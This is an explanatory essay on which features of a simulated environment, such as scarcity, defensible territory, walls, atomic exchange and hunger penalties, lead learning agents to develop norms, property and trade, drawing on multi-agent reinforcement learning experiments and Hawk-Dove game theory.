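# What environment features are needed for norms, property and trust to emerge among learning agents

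## What does it mean for norms, property and trust to emerge?

Some researchers study how social order arises by simulating it. They put several learning agents (programs that change their behaviour through experience) into a small artificial world and watch how the agents treat one another. Some groups eat all the food and then earn nothing. Others learn to hold territory, swap goods, take turns at dull work or punish a member who takes too much. A programmer can remove one feature of the simulated world, run it again and compare the results, which nobody can do with the history of a real village. These experiments therefore bear on the old question in economics and philosophy of what a group needs before rules, ownership and mutual reliance appear among its members. They also bear on whether artificial agents could learn cooperative habits in the same way.

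The approach is older than modern machine learning. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to enter programs in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, a grid on which simple agents gathered sugar and, in some versions, traded it for spice. The agents in both projects followed rules that people had written for them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network instead learns its behaviour by trial and error. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) traces the first uses of this method on social dilemmas to 2016 and 2017. Since 2023, when a Stanford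 group filled a simulated town with twenty-five characters run by a large language model, a second line of work has used agents that can already use language before the simulation starts.

### A river, an orchard and five learners

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called Clean Up that many later studies have reused. Five agents share a flat grid with an orchard in one part and a river in another. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. New waste appears in the river at random, on about half of all time steps. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing once waste covers 40% of it. The game starts just past that point, so no agent can eat until at least one of them cleans the river. To clean, an agent has to leave the orchard, walk up to the waste and fire a cleaning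 beam at it, and the resulting apples go to whichever agents are in the orchard.

Here, the environment is everything outside the agents that the designer fixes, such as the map, the waste, the points and the available moves. At each time step, an agent receives an observation, in this case a 15-by-15 window of squares around its position, and picks an action, such as stepping forward, turning or firing. The environment then updates and returns a reward, which is the points the agent has just earned. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network that starts out random, so an untrained agent wanders about and eats apples by accident. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run of the game, after which the map resets but the learned policy carries over.

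What the learning method tries to raise is the expected sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set the discount factor γ at 0.99 in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. An agent therefore values an apple a hundred time steps away at about 37% of an apple now, which already inclines it to choose the orchard over the river.

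In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do all this at once, each adjusting its policy to raise its own reward. Each agent must therefore also learn about the others. When one gets faster at reaching apples, fewer are left for the rest, and their old habits may stop earning them as much reward. Agents also have no single action for cooperating. As Hertz and colleagues stress, they have to build cooperation from steps, turns and beam shots that mean nothing individually, and the right sequence depends on the state of the map. Ordinary self-interested learners rarely manage it. In the 2018 experiments, they failed to reach good outcomes for the group, and in the 2025 study, most algorithms did not cooperate in Clean Up at all.

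### Agents that have read about people

A language-model agent starts from a very different place, because its decisions come from a model already trained on human text, which is full of promises, thefts, queues and apologies. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes an old puzzle about a cleaning robot that ought to bin a stray candy wrapper but put a stray phone aside for its owner. Engineers once expected to have to spell out that difference by hand, but a language model has already learned it. An agent built on such a model therefore has a working notion of ownership from its first move in a simulated world.

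In most studies the model's parameters also stay frozen, and it learns only from text, namely a record of events and any notes it has kept. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in a variant of Clean Up where the agents had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials on the same map. Between trials an agent kept only its evidence about the rules, summaries of earlier play and a short list of lessons in its own words. Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, so the agents did learn from these notes. Part of what they learned was to leave the cleaning to others. In nearly every team, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on, and one agent wrote that it could rely on the others' cleaning while it harvested.

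Some researchers do train the weights. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes small language models with a separate set of trainable add-on weights for each agent. Without that training, the same models scored zero in Clean Up, so having read about cooperation was not enough to get them across the grid to the river.

### Which goods cause the trouble

Clean Up is a social dilemma, where each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Social dilemmas differ greatly depending on the kind of good involved. The political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom classified goods by how hard it is to keep others from using them, and by whether one person's use leaves less for the next. Both properties are matters of degree, though a table has to show them as separate categories.

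| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep others out** | Common-pool resource: fishery, groundwater basin | Public good: national defence, weather forecasts |
| **Easy to keep others out** | Private good: food, clothing | Toll good: theatre, private club |

Most of the dilemmas studied in these simulations fall in the upper row. With a common-pool resource, people are tempted to take too much, so cooperating means holding back. With a public good, they are tempted to let others provide it, so cooperating means doing some of the work. The clean river is a public good because it makes apples grow faster for everyone in the orchard, including agents that have never cleared any waste. The apples themselves are not a public good, since an apple eaten by one agent is no longer available to the others.

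A good can also change category in the table when the environment changes. A wall or a weapon makes it easier to exclude others. In an orchard experiment in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), a beam that briefly removed rivals let some agents treat part of a commons as their own.

To test whether the game is a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues measured the average payoffs of cooperators, C(k), and defectors, D(k), when k out of N agents cooperate. The definition in the 2018 paper requires that universal cooperation yield more than universal defection, C(N) > D(0), and more than being the only cooperator among defectors. Defecting must also yield more than cooperating either when few others cooperate, called fear, or when many do, called greed. To measure these payoffs, the researchers removed the cleaning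 ability from some agents, forcing them to free ride, and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward so that they would clean. The resulting payoff curves met the definition.

### Norms, property and trust in a world of grid squares

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and usually back with sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives brushing one's teeth in the morning as an example of a regular behaviour that is not a norm, because people would do it whether or not they expected others to. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm when they believe that others both follow it and think it ought to be followed.

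A network trained to collect apples has no obvious counterpart to that last belief. Experimenters therefore tend to look at sanctions, the costs or benefits that one agent imposes on another in response to its behaviour. Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, general across a large group of strangers, encourages it or discourages its opposite. An observer can count sanctions but has to check what prompted them. In the version of Clean Up in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test games, agents can fire a beam that removes its target from play for 50 steps. An agent that fires at idlers is sanctioning them, but one that fires at whoever stands nearest the apples may only be removing a competitor.

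An institution is a lasting set of rules, with some means of deciding and enforcing them, that shapes what agents can do. *What Are Institutions?* (Hodgson, 2006) uses a broader definition that covers all established and prevalent social rules that structure interaction, including language and table manners. The narrower definition is more useful for simulations, because under the broader one almost any stable habit could count as an institution.

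Possession is holding or controlling a thing, while property is possession that others respect or a group upholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of a factory owner who, when workers occupy her plant, can call the police instead of relying on her own strength. By that standard, an agent that guards a patch of orchard with a beam has possession. Other agents keeping off while the guard is away, or a bystander punishing an intruder, would be evidence of property. David Hume traced property to a convention, which *Property and its Enemies* (2004) restates as a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. Hume also tied property to scarcity, an early claim about a necessary feature of the environment.

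An agent trusts another when it acts in a way that leaves it open to loss if the other does not reciprocate. Exchange requires trust when the goods change hands one after the other, because the agent that goes first may give up its good and get nothing back. In atomic exchange, the software swaps both goods in a single step, which removes this risk and the need for trust.

Both property and trust could emerge in Clean Up. As Hertz and colleagues point out, a group could divide the river and orchard into plots, with each agent tending and harvesting its own. This requires agents to respect each other's boundaries. Or the agents could take turns cleaning, so that whoever cleans today trusts somebody else to clean tomorrow.

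### Enforced, built in or learned

If five agents keep the river clean, that is only weak evidence that cooperation has emerged, because the behaviour could have come from the software, the agents' design or learning.

The environment may enforce the behavior. If the software marched every agent to the river at fixed intervals, we would learn nothing about the agents from the clean water. Hodgson makes a similar point about people, who need no norm or sanction where the laws of nature leave only one option. In a simulation, the code sets the laws of nature, and it often enforces property. Hertz and colleagues note that in two prominent trading studies, no agent could steal from another's inventory and agreed swaps went through automatically. Those agents did learn to trade, but the code guaranteed secure ownership from the start.

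Or the designer may have built the agents to want it. The 2018 experiments gave each agent i an adjusted reward, adapted from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

rᵢ is the agent's own earnings and rⱼ those of each other agent. The α term works like envy, lowering an agent's reward when it has fallen behind, and the β term works like guilt, lowering the reward when the agent has pulled ahead. In the moving game, running totals of recent earnings replace single payoffs. Guilt solved Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two learned to do large amounts of cleaning consistently. Envy did not help there. These results help show which motives suffice, but the researchers supplied the concern with other agents' earnings. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026)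 likewise studies Clean Up with agents at various preset levels of altruism. Pretraining on human text also belongs under this heading. When a language-model agent leaves another's pile of fruit alone, it may be repeating what people have written about such situations.

In the strict sense, a behaviour emerges only if the agents learn it and it lasts. Their rewards must cover only their own gains, the software must allow idleness and theft, and nothing in their starting state can favour the behaviour.

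Real experiments usually mix the sources, so it helps to consider each part of a result separately. In the 2025 study by Hughes and colleagues, human groups succeeded at Clean Up when players could identify each other and track contributions, and failed when everyone was anonymous. The artificial agents showed the same contrast. The researchers built in the agents' dislike of having a worse reputation than their peers, and the environment supplied the information about who had cleaned. The agents learned on their own to share the job by taking turns, as the humans did, although they could have divided up the territory instead. Hughes and colleagues add that anonymity would probably not affect agents that cooperate for other reasons, such as guilt over unequal earnings. If that is right, whether cooperation needs public information depends on the kind of agent as well as the environment.

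### Two ways for a feature to be necessary

A feature may be necessary because no stable outcome of the desired kind exists without it. In the notation above, a group with k cooperators is stable when no cooperator gains by defecting, C(k) ≥ D(k−1), and no defector gains by cooperating, D(k) ≥ C(k+1). In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting always gives a higher payoff, so only k = 0 is stable. If the game is repeated with no known last round, mutual cooperation can become stable because players can retaliate against defection in later rounds. Purely self-interested players therefore need repetition or some substitute for it, such as an enforceable contract, whatever learning method they use.

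A feature may also be necessary only because a given learning method can't find the outcome without it in the training time allowed. Suppose a swap requires two agents to make five particular moves each, and untrained agents choose at random among eight actions. The chance that both make the right moves on one attempt is one in 8¹⁰, or about one in a billion. Agents can therefore fail to discover trade even when it is a good equilibrium. An agent that gives without receiving also earns nothing, so the first steps towards trade bring no reward to learn from.

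The usual test is an ablation, which removes or alters one feature and leaves the rest alone. If the behaviour disappears, these agents needed the feature under this training, but other agents might not. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that their agents learned to trade with atomic exchange but not with generic "give" and "drop" actions, even though those actions would have allowed trade. According to Hertz and colleagues, Garbus and Pollack obtained trade a year later with generic "pick up" and "drop" actions. Atomic exchange was therefore necessary in the earlier set-up but not for trade in general.

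In an ablation, therefore, one clear success without a feature refutes the claim that every learner needs it, but repeated failures don't prove the claim, because a better learner, or the same one with ten times the training, might have succeeded. Showing that no stable outcome exists requires a mathematical argument, and most games with maps and moving agents are too complicated for one.

Successes need checking too, since a behaviour can appear for a while without being stable. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard environment, apples stayed plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes because the agents had not yet learned to pick them efficiently, rather than because they were showing restraint.

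## When do agents begin to claim and defend resources?

Apples in that orchard ran short once the agents became good at picking them, and the agents began shooting one another with the beam. In one version of the experiment, an agent also held a patch of ground against all the others. Whether that is a beginning of ownership depends on how the others respond. Biologists faced much the same question in the 1970s, when they tried to explain why an animal that finds a territory occupied often leaves without a serious fight.

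### Why an intruder might back down

Their theory starts from the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource worth v. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that costs c. A Dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other attacks. Two Doves each win half the time, so they average v/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole resource. Two Hawks are each equally likely to win or be injured, so they average (v − c)/2. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population plays it, a rare newcomer playing something else does worse.

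Suppose the resource is worth 4 points (v) and an injury takes away 10 (c). A Hawk among Doves gets 4 points per meeting while the Doves average 2, so Hawks spread. But in a population of Hawks, the average is −3 and a Dove gets 0, so Doves spread. The population settles when animals play Hawk in 40% of meetings, which is v/c. Both strategies then average 1.2 points, and both animals play Hawk and fight in 16% of meetings.

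Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, extended the game so that one of the two animals was there first and counts as the owner. This allows a third strategy, later named Bourgeois, in which an animal fights if it is the owner and yields if it is the intruder. If every animal is the owner in half of its meetings, the row player's average payoffs are:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
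|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bourgeois** | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

A Bourgeois agent that meets another earns 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 2. A Hawk in a Bourgeois population also earns 4 as owner, but it averages −3 when it attacks an owner, so its overall average is 0.5. A Dove averages 1. Neither Hawks nor Doves can spread, and the population earns more than the 1.2 it earned before, with no injuries.

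The result depends on an injury doing more harm than the prize is worth. A Hawk earns (3v − c)/4 against Bourgeois, which exceeds the v/2 that Bourgeois earns against another Bourgeois when v is larger than c. If the numbers are swapped, so that the prize is worth 10 and an injured animal loses 4, a Hawk earns 6.5 where Bourgeois earns 5, and everybody ends up fighting. Desperation could have the same effect, because an animal that will starve without the resource has little to lose by fighting.

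Both animals must also be able to tell who came first. In a related model by Maynard Smith and Parker, animals judged each other's size. Escalated fights came back when they relaxed the assumption of perfect information, because each side could believe that it held the winning role. Male speckled wood butterflies hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and an intruder leaves almost at once, even if the occupant arrived only seconds earlier. When the biologist Davies tricked pairs of males into each "believing" that it had arrived first, their contests lasted ten times as long, according to a passage that Econlib (2013) quotes from the economist Herbert Gintis.

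The convention breaks down if intruders contest owners' claims too often. In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, Bowles and Choi (2019) assume that a Bourgeois intruder contests the owner's claim, by mistake or on purpose, with probability μ. With the values above, Bourgeois then averages 2 − 5μ against itself, and a Dove averages 1 − μ against Bourgeois. Doves therefore do better once intruders contest more than a quarter of claims.

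In theory, the opposite convention works just as well. If owners always yield and intruders always fight, everybody again averages 2 and newcomers again do worse. Yet *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes this behaviour as almost nonexistent in nature, so something must favour the owner from the start. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a small difference in stakes can be enough. If owners have more to gain, a population that at first ignores ownership moves towards letting owners win and never towards the reverse. Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, connected this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because it is theirs. He modelled the effect as respect for property without any court to enforce it.

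A stable convention can also be hard to reach. In the simulations of *Punish the thief*, the first animals did not defend anything. Ownership then evolved only when fights did very little harm, which is nearly the opposite of the condition for stability. When fights did more harm, defence died out and theft stayed common. Ownership could evolve even with very harmful fights once intruders were able to notice how aggressive an owner was and adjust.

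The way agents learn also matters. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* considers agents who copy whichever member of a pair did better. A Hawk always earns more than the Dove it meets, so the whole population becomes Hawks, even though with the numbers above everyone then loses 3 per meeting. Reinforcement learners follow a different rule from both natural selection and imitation, so they may not reach the Bourgeois convention even though it is stable in theory.

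### Worth defending and cheap to defend

The Hawk-Dove game assumes the resource already exists, but many valuable things exist only because somebody made them. Gintis wrote of a pair of sparrows that spent days building a nest in his garden. Another pair, equally strong, would value the finished nest just as much, but if sparrows benefited from stealing nests, none would build one.

Farming poses the same problem on a larger scale. A farmer has to set aside seed, prepare a field and wait for the harvest, and gets nothing back if others take it. Bowles and Choi argue that mobile hunter-gatherers could hardly have solved this by extending property to their wild food, which was too scattered to guard. Recent foraging peoples in one sample used about 60 square kilometres of land for every five people. An early European wheat farmer could get more than two-thirds of a family's yearly calories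 from a single hectare, one six-thousandth of that area. When food is not worth fighting over, its holder may let others take some, which anthropologists call tolerated theft.

Property in this model also has a serious rival, which is sharing. Bowles and Choi pit Bourgeois players against "Civic" ones, who divide food equally with anyone who shares and fight anyone with a reputation for refusing. Both all-Civic and all-Bourgeois populations are stable. Starting from a population of sharers, Bourgeois pays only once its share of the population exceeds

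b* = [(v + c)(1 − μ) + 2cμ] / 2c

With v = 4 and c = 10, that is 70% when nobody contests possession and 85% when intruders contest it half the time. One person who respects and defends property among sharers will end up in fights. Two Batek men in Malaysia learned something similar about 50 years ago. They planted rice, but the rest of their group harvested it. The group's norms required large amounts of food to be shared, so the two men gave up farming.

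Bowles and Choi argue that settled foragers were probably the first to adopt property. People who lived all year beside a rich fishery or a migration route could accumulate houses, stores and fishing gear, and it was fairly obvious who held them. Clear possession corresponds to a lower μ, which reduces the share of converts needed for a group to switch to property and makes chance conversions less harmful. The switch therefore becomes more likely, though still rare. Groups that had made it could then extend property to crops, even if farming produced no more food per hour of work than foraging.

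An earlier simulation by the same two economists, *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), reached a similar conclusion: farming spread with new property rights because people could mark off and defend crops, dwellings and animals. The original tests changed one parameter at a time. Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015), in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, re-examined the model by varying several of its parameters at once, and found that property rights still helped farming spread. How easily others could contest farmed goods had an identifiable effect on the outcome, but how easily they could contest wild food made little difference.

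I would put limited weight on this as history, because property left few traces before the invention of writing and the model is built on the assumption that crops were easier to defend than wild food. But the mechanism is clear enough to test in other settings. If it holds there, agents will claim a resource when it is valuable, concentrated and easy to defend.

### Twelve agents and a beam

Perolat and colleagues put learning agents in a setting where these predictions could fail. Twelve agents share a map with patches of apples. The chance that an apple grows back on a given time step depends on how many other apples are within two squares: 10% if there are more than four, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. A patch picked clean therefore stays bare until the map resets, after about 1,000 steps. But an agent that leaves an apple to help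 the patch regrow risks losing it to another agent.

Each agent can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Firing and being hit don't directly change an agent's points, but the victim loses time in which it could have eaten, and the shooter loses time chasing and aiming. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the problem with twelve agents was not an inability to learn how to manage the orchard.

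The first of three training phases, which the researchers call naivety, lasted about 900 episodes. Apples were plentiful, and agents soon stopped firing because it gained them nothing. The second phase, tragedy, ran from about episode 900 to episode 1,500. Agents headed straight for the densest patches, and at the height of this phase they had stripped the map by about step 500. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.

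In the third phase, maturity, the agents learned to use the beam. At first they fired when apples were very scarce, since removing a rival left more for the shooter. They gradually began firing when apples were more plentiful. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, and apples lasted through the whole episode.

This recovery did not require restraint. Agents hit by the beam were out of the game for 25 steps and could not eat, so constant firing kept the number of harvesters below what the orchard could support. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. The beam therefore mattered, but random 25-step absences might have protected the apples just as well, and the researchers did not run that comparison. The recovery alone is therefore not evidence that any agent had claimed anything.

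The role of scarcity is also uncertain. Agents began shooting when apples ran short, which fits Hume's view that property is a response to scarcity, but they continued after apples became plentiful again. Scarcity may have made it easier for them to discover that the beam was useful. Training agents with different supplies of apples from the start would test this more directly than watching one supply rise and fall.

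Clear evidence of territory came from a run in which only one of the twelve agents could fire. This agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out of it and collected more apples than they did. The eleven unarmed agents stripped most of the remaining map, while the armed one usually kept a healthy stock on its own ground. With its competitors gone, it was in the same position as the agent that trained alone, because an apple it left would still be there later. This is the standard economic argument for private property, and the network learned to behave accordingly without any concept of property, though the experimenters had given it a monopoly on force.

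### What walls do to equality

Perolat and colleagues next armed all twelve agents and varied the walls. The first map had four walled regions with one entrance each. The second had two more entrances to each region, and the third had no interior walls. Apples were in the same places on all three. A fourth map again had one entrance per region, but the apples in one corner were closer together, so they grew back faster there.

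The researchers compared these maps by how equally the agents' total rewards, R, came out over an episode:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

E measures how equal earnings are. It is 1 if all twelve agents earn the same and 1/12 if one agent takes everything. Earnings were less equal on the maps with single entrances, where one agent could hold off the others from a doorway. The first agent to learn this could take a very large share for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer. On the maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

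This is the cleanest ablation in the study, because the walls changed while the apples stayed the same. It supports Bowles and Choi's emphasis on how easily a resource can be defended, although the two studies have nothing else in common. Exclusion is the obvious explanation for the unequal earnings, but the comparison covers only earnings. Tracking each agent's position, as in the run with one armed agent, would have settled whether exclusion was the cause.

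*The economics of early inequality* describes a loosely similar change in human history, from mobile foraging bands, which were probably highly egalitarian, to societies in which elites controlled access to land and inherited their privileges. The simulation has no inheritance, and the advantage went to whichever agent happened to learn first, but a rich site with one entrance was enough to make that advantage permanent. A designer who adds defensible resources to encourage conservation should expect inequality as well.

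### Why everybody ends up armed

Perolat and colleagues tested whether a few agents could keep using the beam to protect the orchard while the rest picked apples undisturbed. They mixed policies that used the beam with policies that did not, in different proportions, and measured what each kind earned.

After 3,000 episodes of training, agents that fired earned more than agents that did not, whatever the mix of the two. A non-firing agent could always gain by switching, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to fire. But the group's average earnings were highest with seven non-firing agents. Plausibly, some shooting protects the apples, but beyond a certain point more shooting only wastes the time of shooters and victims. Once there were more than five non-firing agents, each further agent that gave up firing raised the earnings of the remaining shooters and lowered those of the other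 non-firing agents.

The Hawk-Dove game helps explain this. Respect for owners is stable only if the harm from losing a fight outweighs the prize. In this orchard, a hit only puts the victim out of play for 25 of about 1,000 steps and does no lasting damage. That is much closer to the version of the game in which the prize is worth 10, an injury subtracts 4, and everybody fights. A longer time-out or a loss of points would be an obvious thing to try.

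The analysis also limited agents to two choices, a policy that fires and one that does not. It left out the Bourgeois strategy, under which an agent stays out of others' patches and fires at those who enter its own. Universal shooting is therefore an equilibrium of this two-way choice, but a population of Bourgeois agents might also have been stable if the analysis had included them.

### Property, or ground held by force?

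The armed agent in the single-beam run had possession of ground, which it held by force. Perolat and colleagues did not test for signs of property, such as rivals keeping out while the agent was too far away to hit them, or a bystander punishing an intruder.

How far that falls short of property depends on the definition. Gintis sees a natural form of respect for property when an intruder yields to an incumbent without a fight, even with no third party involved. Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the 'economics of property rights' devalues property and legal rights*, criticises economists, including Gintis, for blurring possession and property. He reserves the word property for rights that a legal authority acknowledges and can enforce. On his view, the butterflies have only possession, as would any group of agents without something like a court.

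Hodgson's standard is too strict for these simulations, because it would rule out property in every society without a state. But his complaint identifies a gap in the Bourgeois model, in which an intruder yields only because it expects to get hurt. *The continuing evolution of ownership* adds that first possession is often not the rule among humans. Hunters may have to pass large game to the rest of the group, people in hierarchical societies may have to give things up to those of higher status, and a legal title can override physical possession. A group could therefore have strong ownership rules that don't favor the first possessor.

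The orchard environment made it hard for agents to meet even Gintis's standard. Each agent saw itself in blue and every other agent in red, so it could not tell the others apart. Its policy depended only on its current view, so it could not remember who had arrived first. An agent could still have learned to avoid a place where it was often shot, and twelve agents might in principle have divided the map that way. But these networks could not follow a rule of yielding to another agent because it had arrived first. Their failure to develop that rule is weak evidence about what agents with memory and recognisable neighbours would do.

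Research on small children suggests a better test. In a study that Gintis described, observers at a day care centre watched for attempts by one child to take an object from another. They recorded which child was dominant, whether the taker had played with the object within the previous minute, whether the holder resisted and whether the attempt succeeded. Dominance and prior possession both predicted success. Resistance depended mainly on dominance among toddlers, but among preschoolers it depended mainly on whether the taker had just had the object, as if a child who had just lost a toy had some claim to take it back. Attempts were also less than half as frequent among the preschoolers, at 5.4 an hour against 11.7 among the toddlers.

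The same method would work on simulated agents. Researchers could log every attempt to take a resource and test whether prior possession predicts the outcome after controlling for strength and position. They might well find that agents respect possession only in some cases, as hamadryas baboons do. In an experiment that Gintis also cited, males never took a food can from another male that already had it, but dominant males took it from subordinate females two-thirds of the time.

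Adult humans tend to find territorial solutions quickly. In a computer game described in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, players had to find berries to stay alive and decide whether to fight or flee when two of them reached the same bush, and they behaved like the butterflies. Perolat and colleagues cite experiments by Marco Janssen and Elinor Ostrom in which people playing a game much like the orchard often divided it into territories. The economists Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson studied exchange and theft in laboratory economies where people could take one another's goods. Unlike the orchard agents, these people could also send messages, so a victim could object and a group could discuss a rule.

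However, these comparisons cannot isolate what the orchard lacked, because human participants have lived with fences, queues and locked doors. If they respect a stranger's berry bush, they may be applying a convention they already know. The experiment would then show how readily people extend that convention to a new setting, not that the game's features could produce it from nothing.

Learning agents that start from scratch avoid that problem, but unfortunately few recent studies have used them to look for territory or ownership. In the closest work from 2026, *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, small language models trained on Commons Harvest, a relative of Perolat's orchard, learned to hold back. Roughly two agents harvested while the others waited, although the benefit barely showed in their rewards. The paper describes this as restraint and does not report that any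 agent claimed a particular patch. These agents also did not start from scratch, since they were language models.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) includes territories, but they are scripted. In its cooking tasks, one scripted partner keeps mostly to its own half of the kitchen, or to its own set of workstations, and crosses the boundary only for something urgent. A variant called Invader works in its partner's area and causes collisions. A learner paired with the first partner could discover that staying on its own side earns more reward. Perolat's 2017 experiment left open whether two learners would ever draw such a boundary between themselves, and the question remains unanswered.

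## What do agents need before they learn to trade?

Two agents that each kept to their own half of an orchard might both gain by swapping some of what they grow, but each would first have to give up food it could eat and then get something back for it. Economics textbooks usually skip this step. In the standard example, Alice has corn and wants chickens, Bob has chickens and wants corn, and so they trade. Johanson and colleagues point out that this assumes Alice knows that chickens would make her better off, that Bob has some and wants corn, and that some sequence of actions would exchange the two. Bob has to know the same about his side of the trade. An untrained network has learned none of this, not even that some of the moving shapes around it are other agents with goals.

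Two experiments tested whether such networks could work out trade for themselves, and they reached different answers about what the environment has to supply.

### Apple growers who prefer bananas

Johanson and colleagues trained sixteen agents, eight Apple Farmers and eight Banana Farmers, in a world called Fruit Market. Each episode lasted 1,000 time steps and included five of each kind, chosen at random. An Apple Farmer standing at a ripe apple tree always picked two apples, but at a ripe banana tree its chance of picking two bananas was only 5% per step. It earned 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For Banana Farmers, these numbers were reversed. Swapping one apple for one banana therefore turned 1 point into 8 for both farmers. Even on the worst terms available, three apples for one banana, an Apple Farmer gave up 3 points and got 8.

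To trade, an agent posted an offer to give one, two or three of one fruit for one, two or three of the other, which makes eighteen possible offers. The offer stayed open while the agent walked around. Two offers were compatible if each side offered at least as much as the other asked for. When agents with compatible offers came within four squares of each other, the software swapped the fruit in a single step, favouring the most generous offers if there were several. The environment therefore supplied both atomic exchange and a simple matching service.

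Under these rules, all sixteen agents learned to trade, and were trading steadily within the first 100 million of about 800 million training steps. Early on they ate some of their own fruit. Later they grew the fruit they were good at growing and ate the other kind. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the usual swap went from one-for-one to two-for-two, briefly to three apples for two bananas, and finally to three-for-three, which is the same exchange rate as one-for-one but with more fruit per trade. When apple trees were twice as common, the exchange rate settled at three apples for two bananas.

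### Without the automatic swap

Johanson and colleagues tested the simpler "drop" and "give" actions in separate runs. In one, agents could put a piece of fruit on the ground, and in the other they could hand one to the nearest agent. In both, the agents tried the action a few times early in training and then stopped using it.

They probably stopped because the first steps towards trade did not benefit them. An agent that drops an apple does best, in the short run, by picking it up again and eating it. An agent that is given an apple has no reason to give anything back, because it already has the apple. A posted offer takes only one action, stays open until another agent matches it, and never makes an agent give up its fruit without getting something in return.

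Atomic exchange did not guarantee trade, though. In fourteen runs with different numbers of trees, the software swapped fruit only when two offers matched exactly, and four of those runs had little or no trade. If each farmer picks at random among the nine offers that sell its own fruit, the chance that two farmers' offers match exactly is one in nine, while the chance that they are compatible is four in nine.

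Exact matching also made prices harder to change, which Johanson and colleagues considered the bigger problem. Under the original rule, a Banana Farmer could offer two bananas for an apple and still trade with anyone asking for only one banana. Under exact matching, it had to wait for an Apple Farmer to notice the better offer and change its own offer to match. Prices often stayed at one-for-one even when one fruit was scarce.

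In another variant, agents used one action for each apple or banana they added to or removed from an offer. They learned to enter what they wanted before what they would give, so that a half-finished offer could not trade away their fruit for too little. But trade emerged in only four of fourteen runs: two with the usual number of each kind of tree, and two with twice the usual number of one kind.

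Distance mattered much less. With the original offers, agents learned to trade even when they had to stand on neighbouring squares, though this took longer. They also learned when they could trade across almost the whole map.

### How hunger helped

An agent in Fruit Market that had not eaten for 30 steps lost 1 point per step until it ate. Trained agents almost never incurred this penalty, but when Johanson and colleagues set it to zero, almost no trade appeared and the agents earned far fewer points in total.

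One of the two explanations they considered was that agents without the penalty ate each fruit as soon as they picked it. An agent that has just learned that eating brings reward will do this, and an offer made with no fruit in hand has no effect. The penalty gives an agent a reason to keep a fruit or two, so a random offer can then lead to a swap.

The other explanation was that agents picked the wrong fruit. An Apple Farmer has to wait 20 steps on average to pick bananas, but then gets two, worth 16 points. Without a penalty for going hungry in the meantime, the wait is worthwhile. But the farmer then has few apples, which are what a Banana Farmer wants. The penalty makes it worth picking apples as well, because they are quick to get.

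Without the hunger penalty, agents carried less than one fruit of each kind on average, and Apple Farmers grew mostly bananas. Trade could therefore have failed because agents ate their fruit immediately or because they grew the wrong kind. To separate these explanations, Johanson and colleagues ran a third condition, also without the penalty, in which farmers could not pick the other fruit. Every farmer now grew something it could sell, but could still eat it immediately. Trade should have failed again if immediate eating were the whole problem, and appeared as readily as it did with the penalty if growing the wrong fruit were.

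Trade did appear later. For about the first 30 million steps, agents ate their fruit almost at once and carried almost none. They began to keep some around the time that trade started to increase rapidly. Both problems therefore seem to have contributed to the delay.

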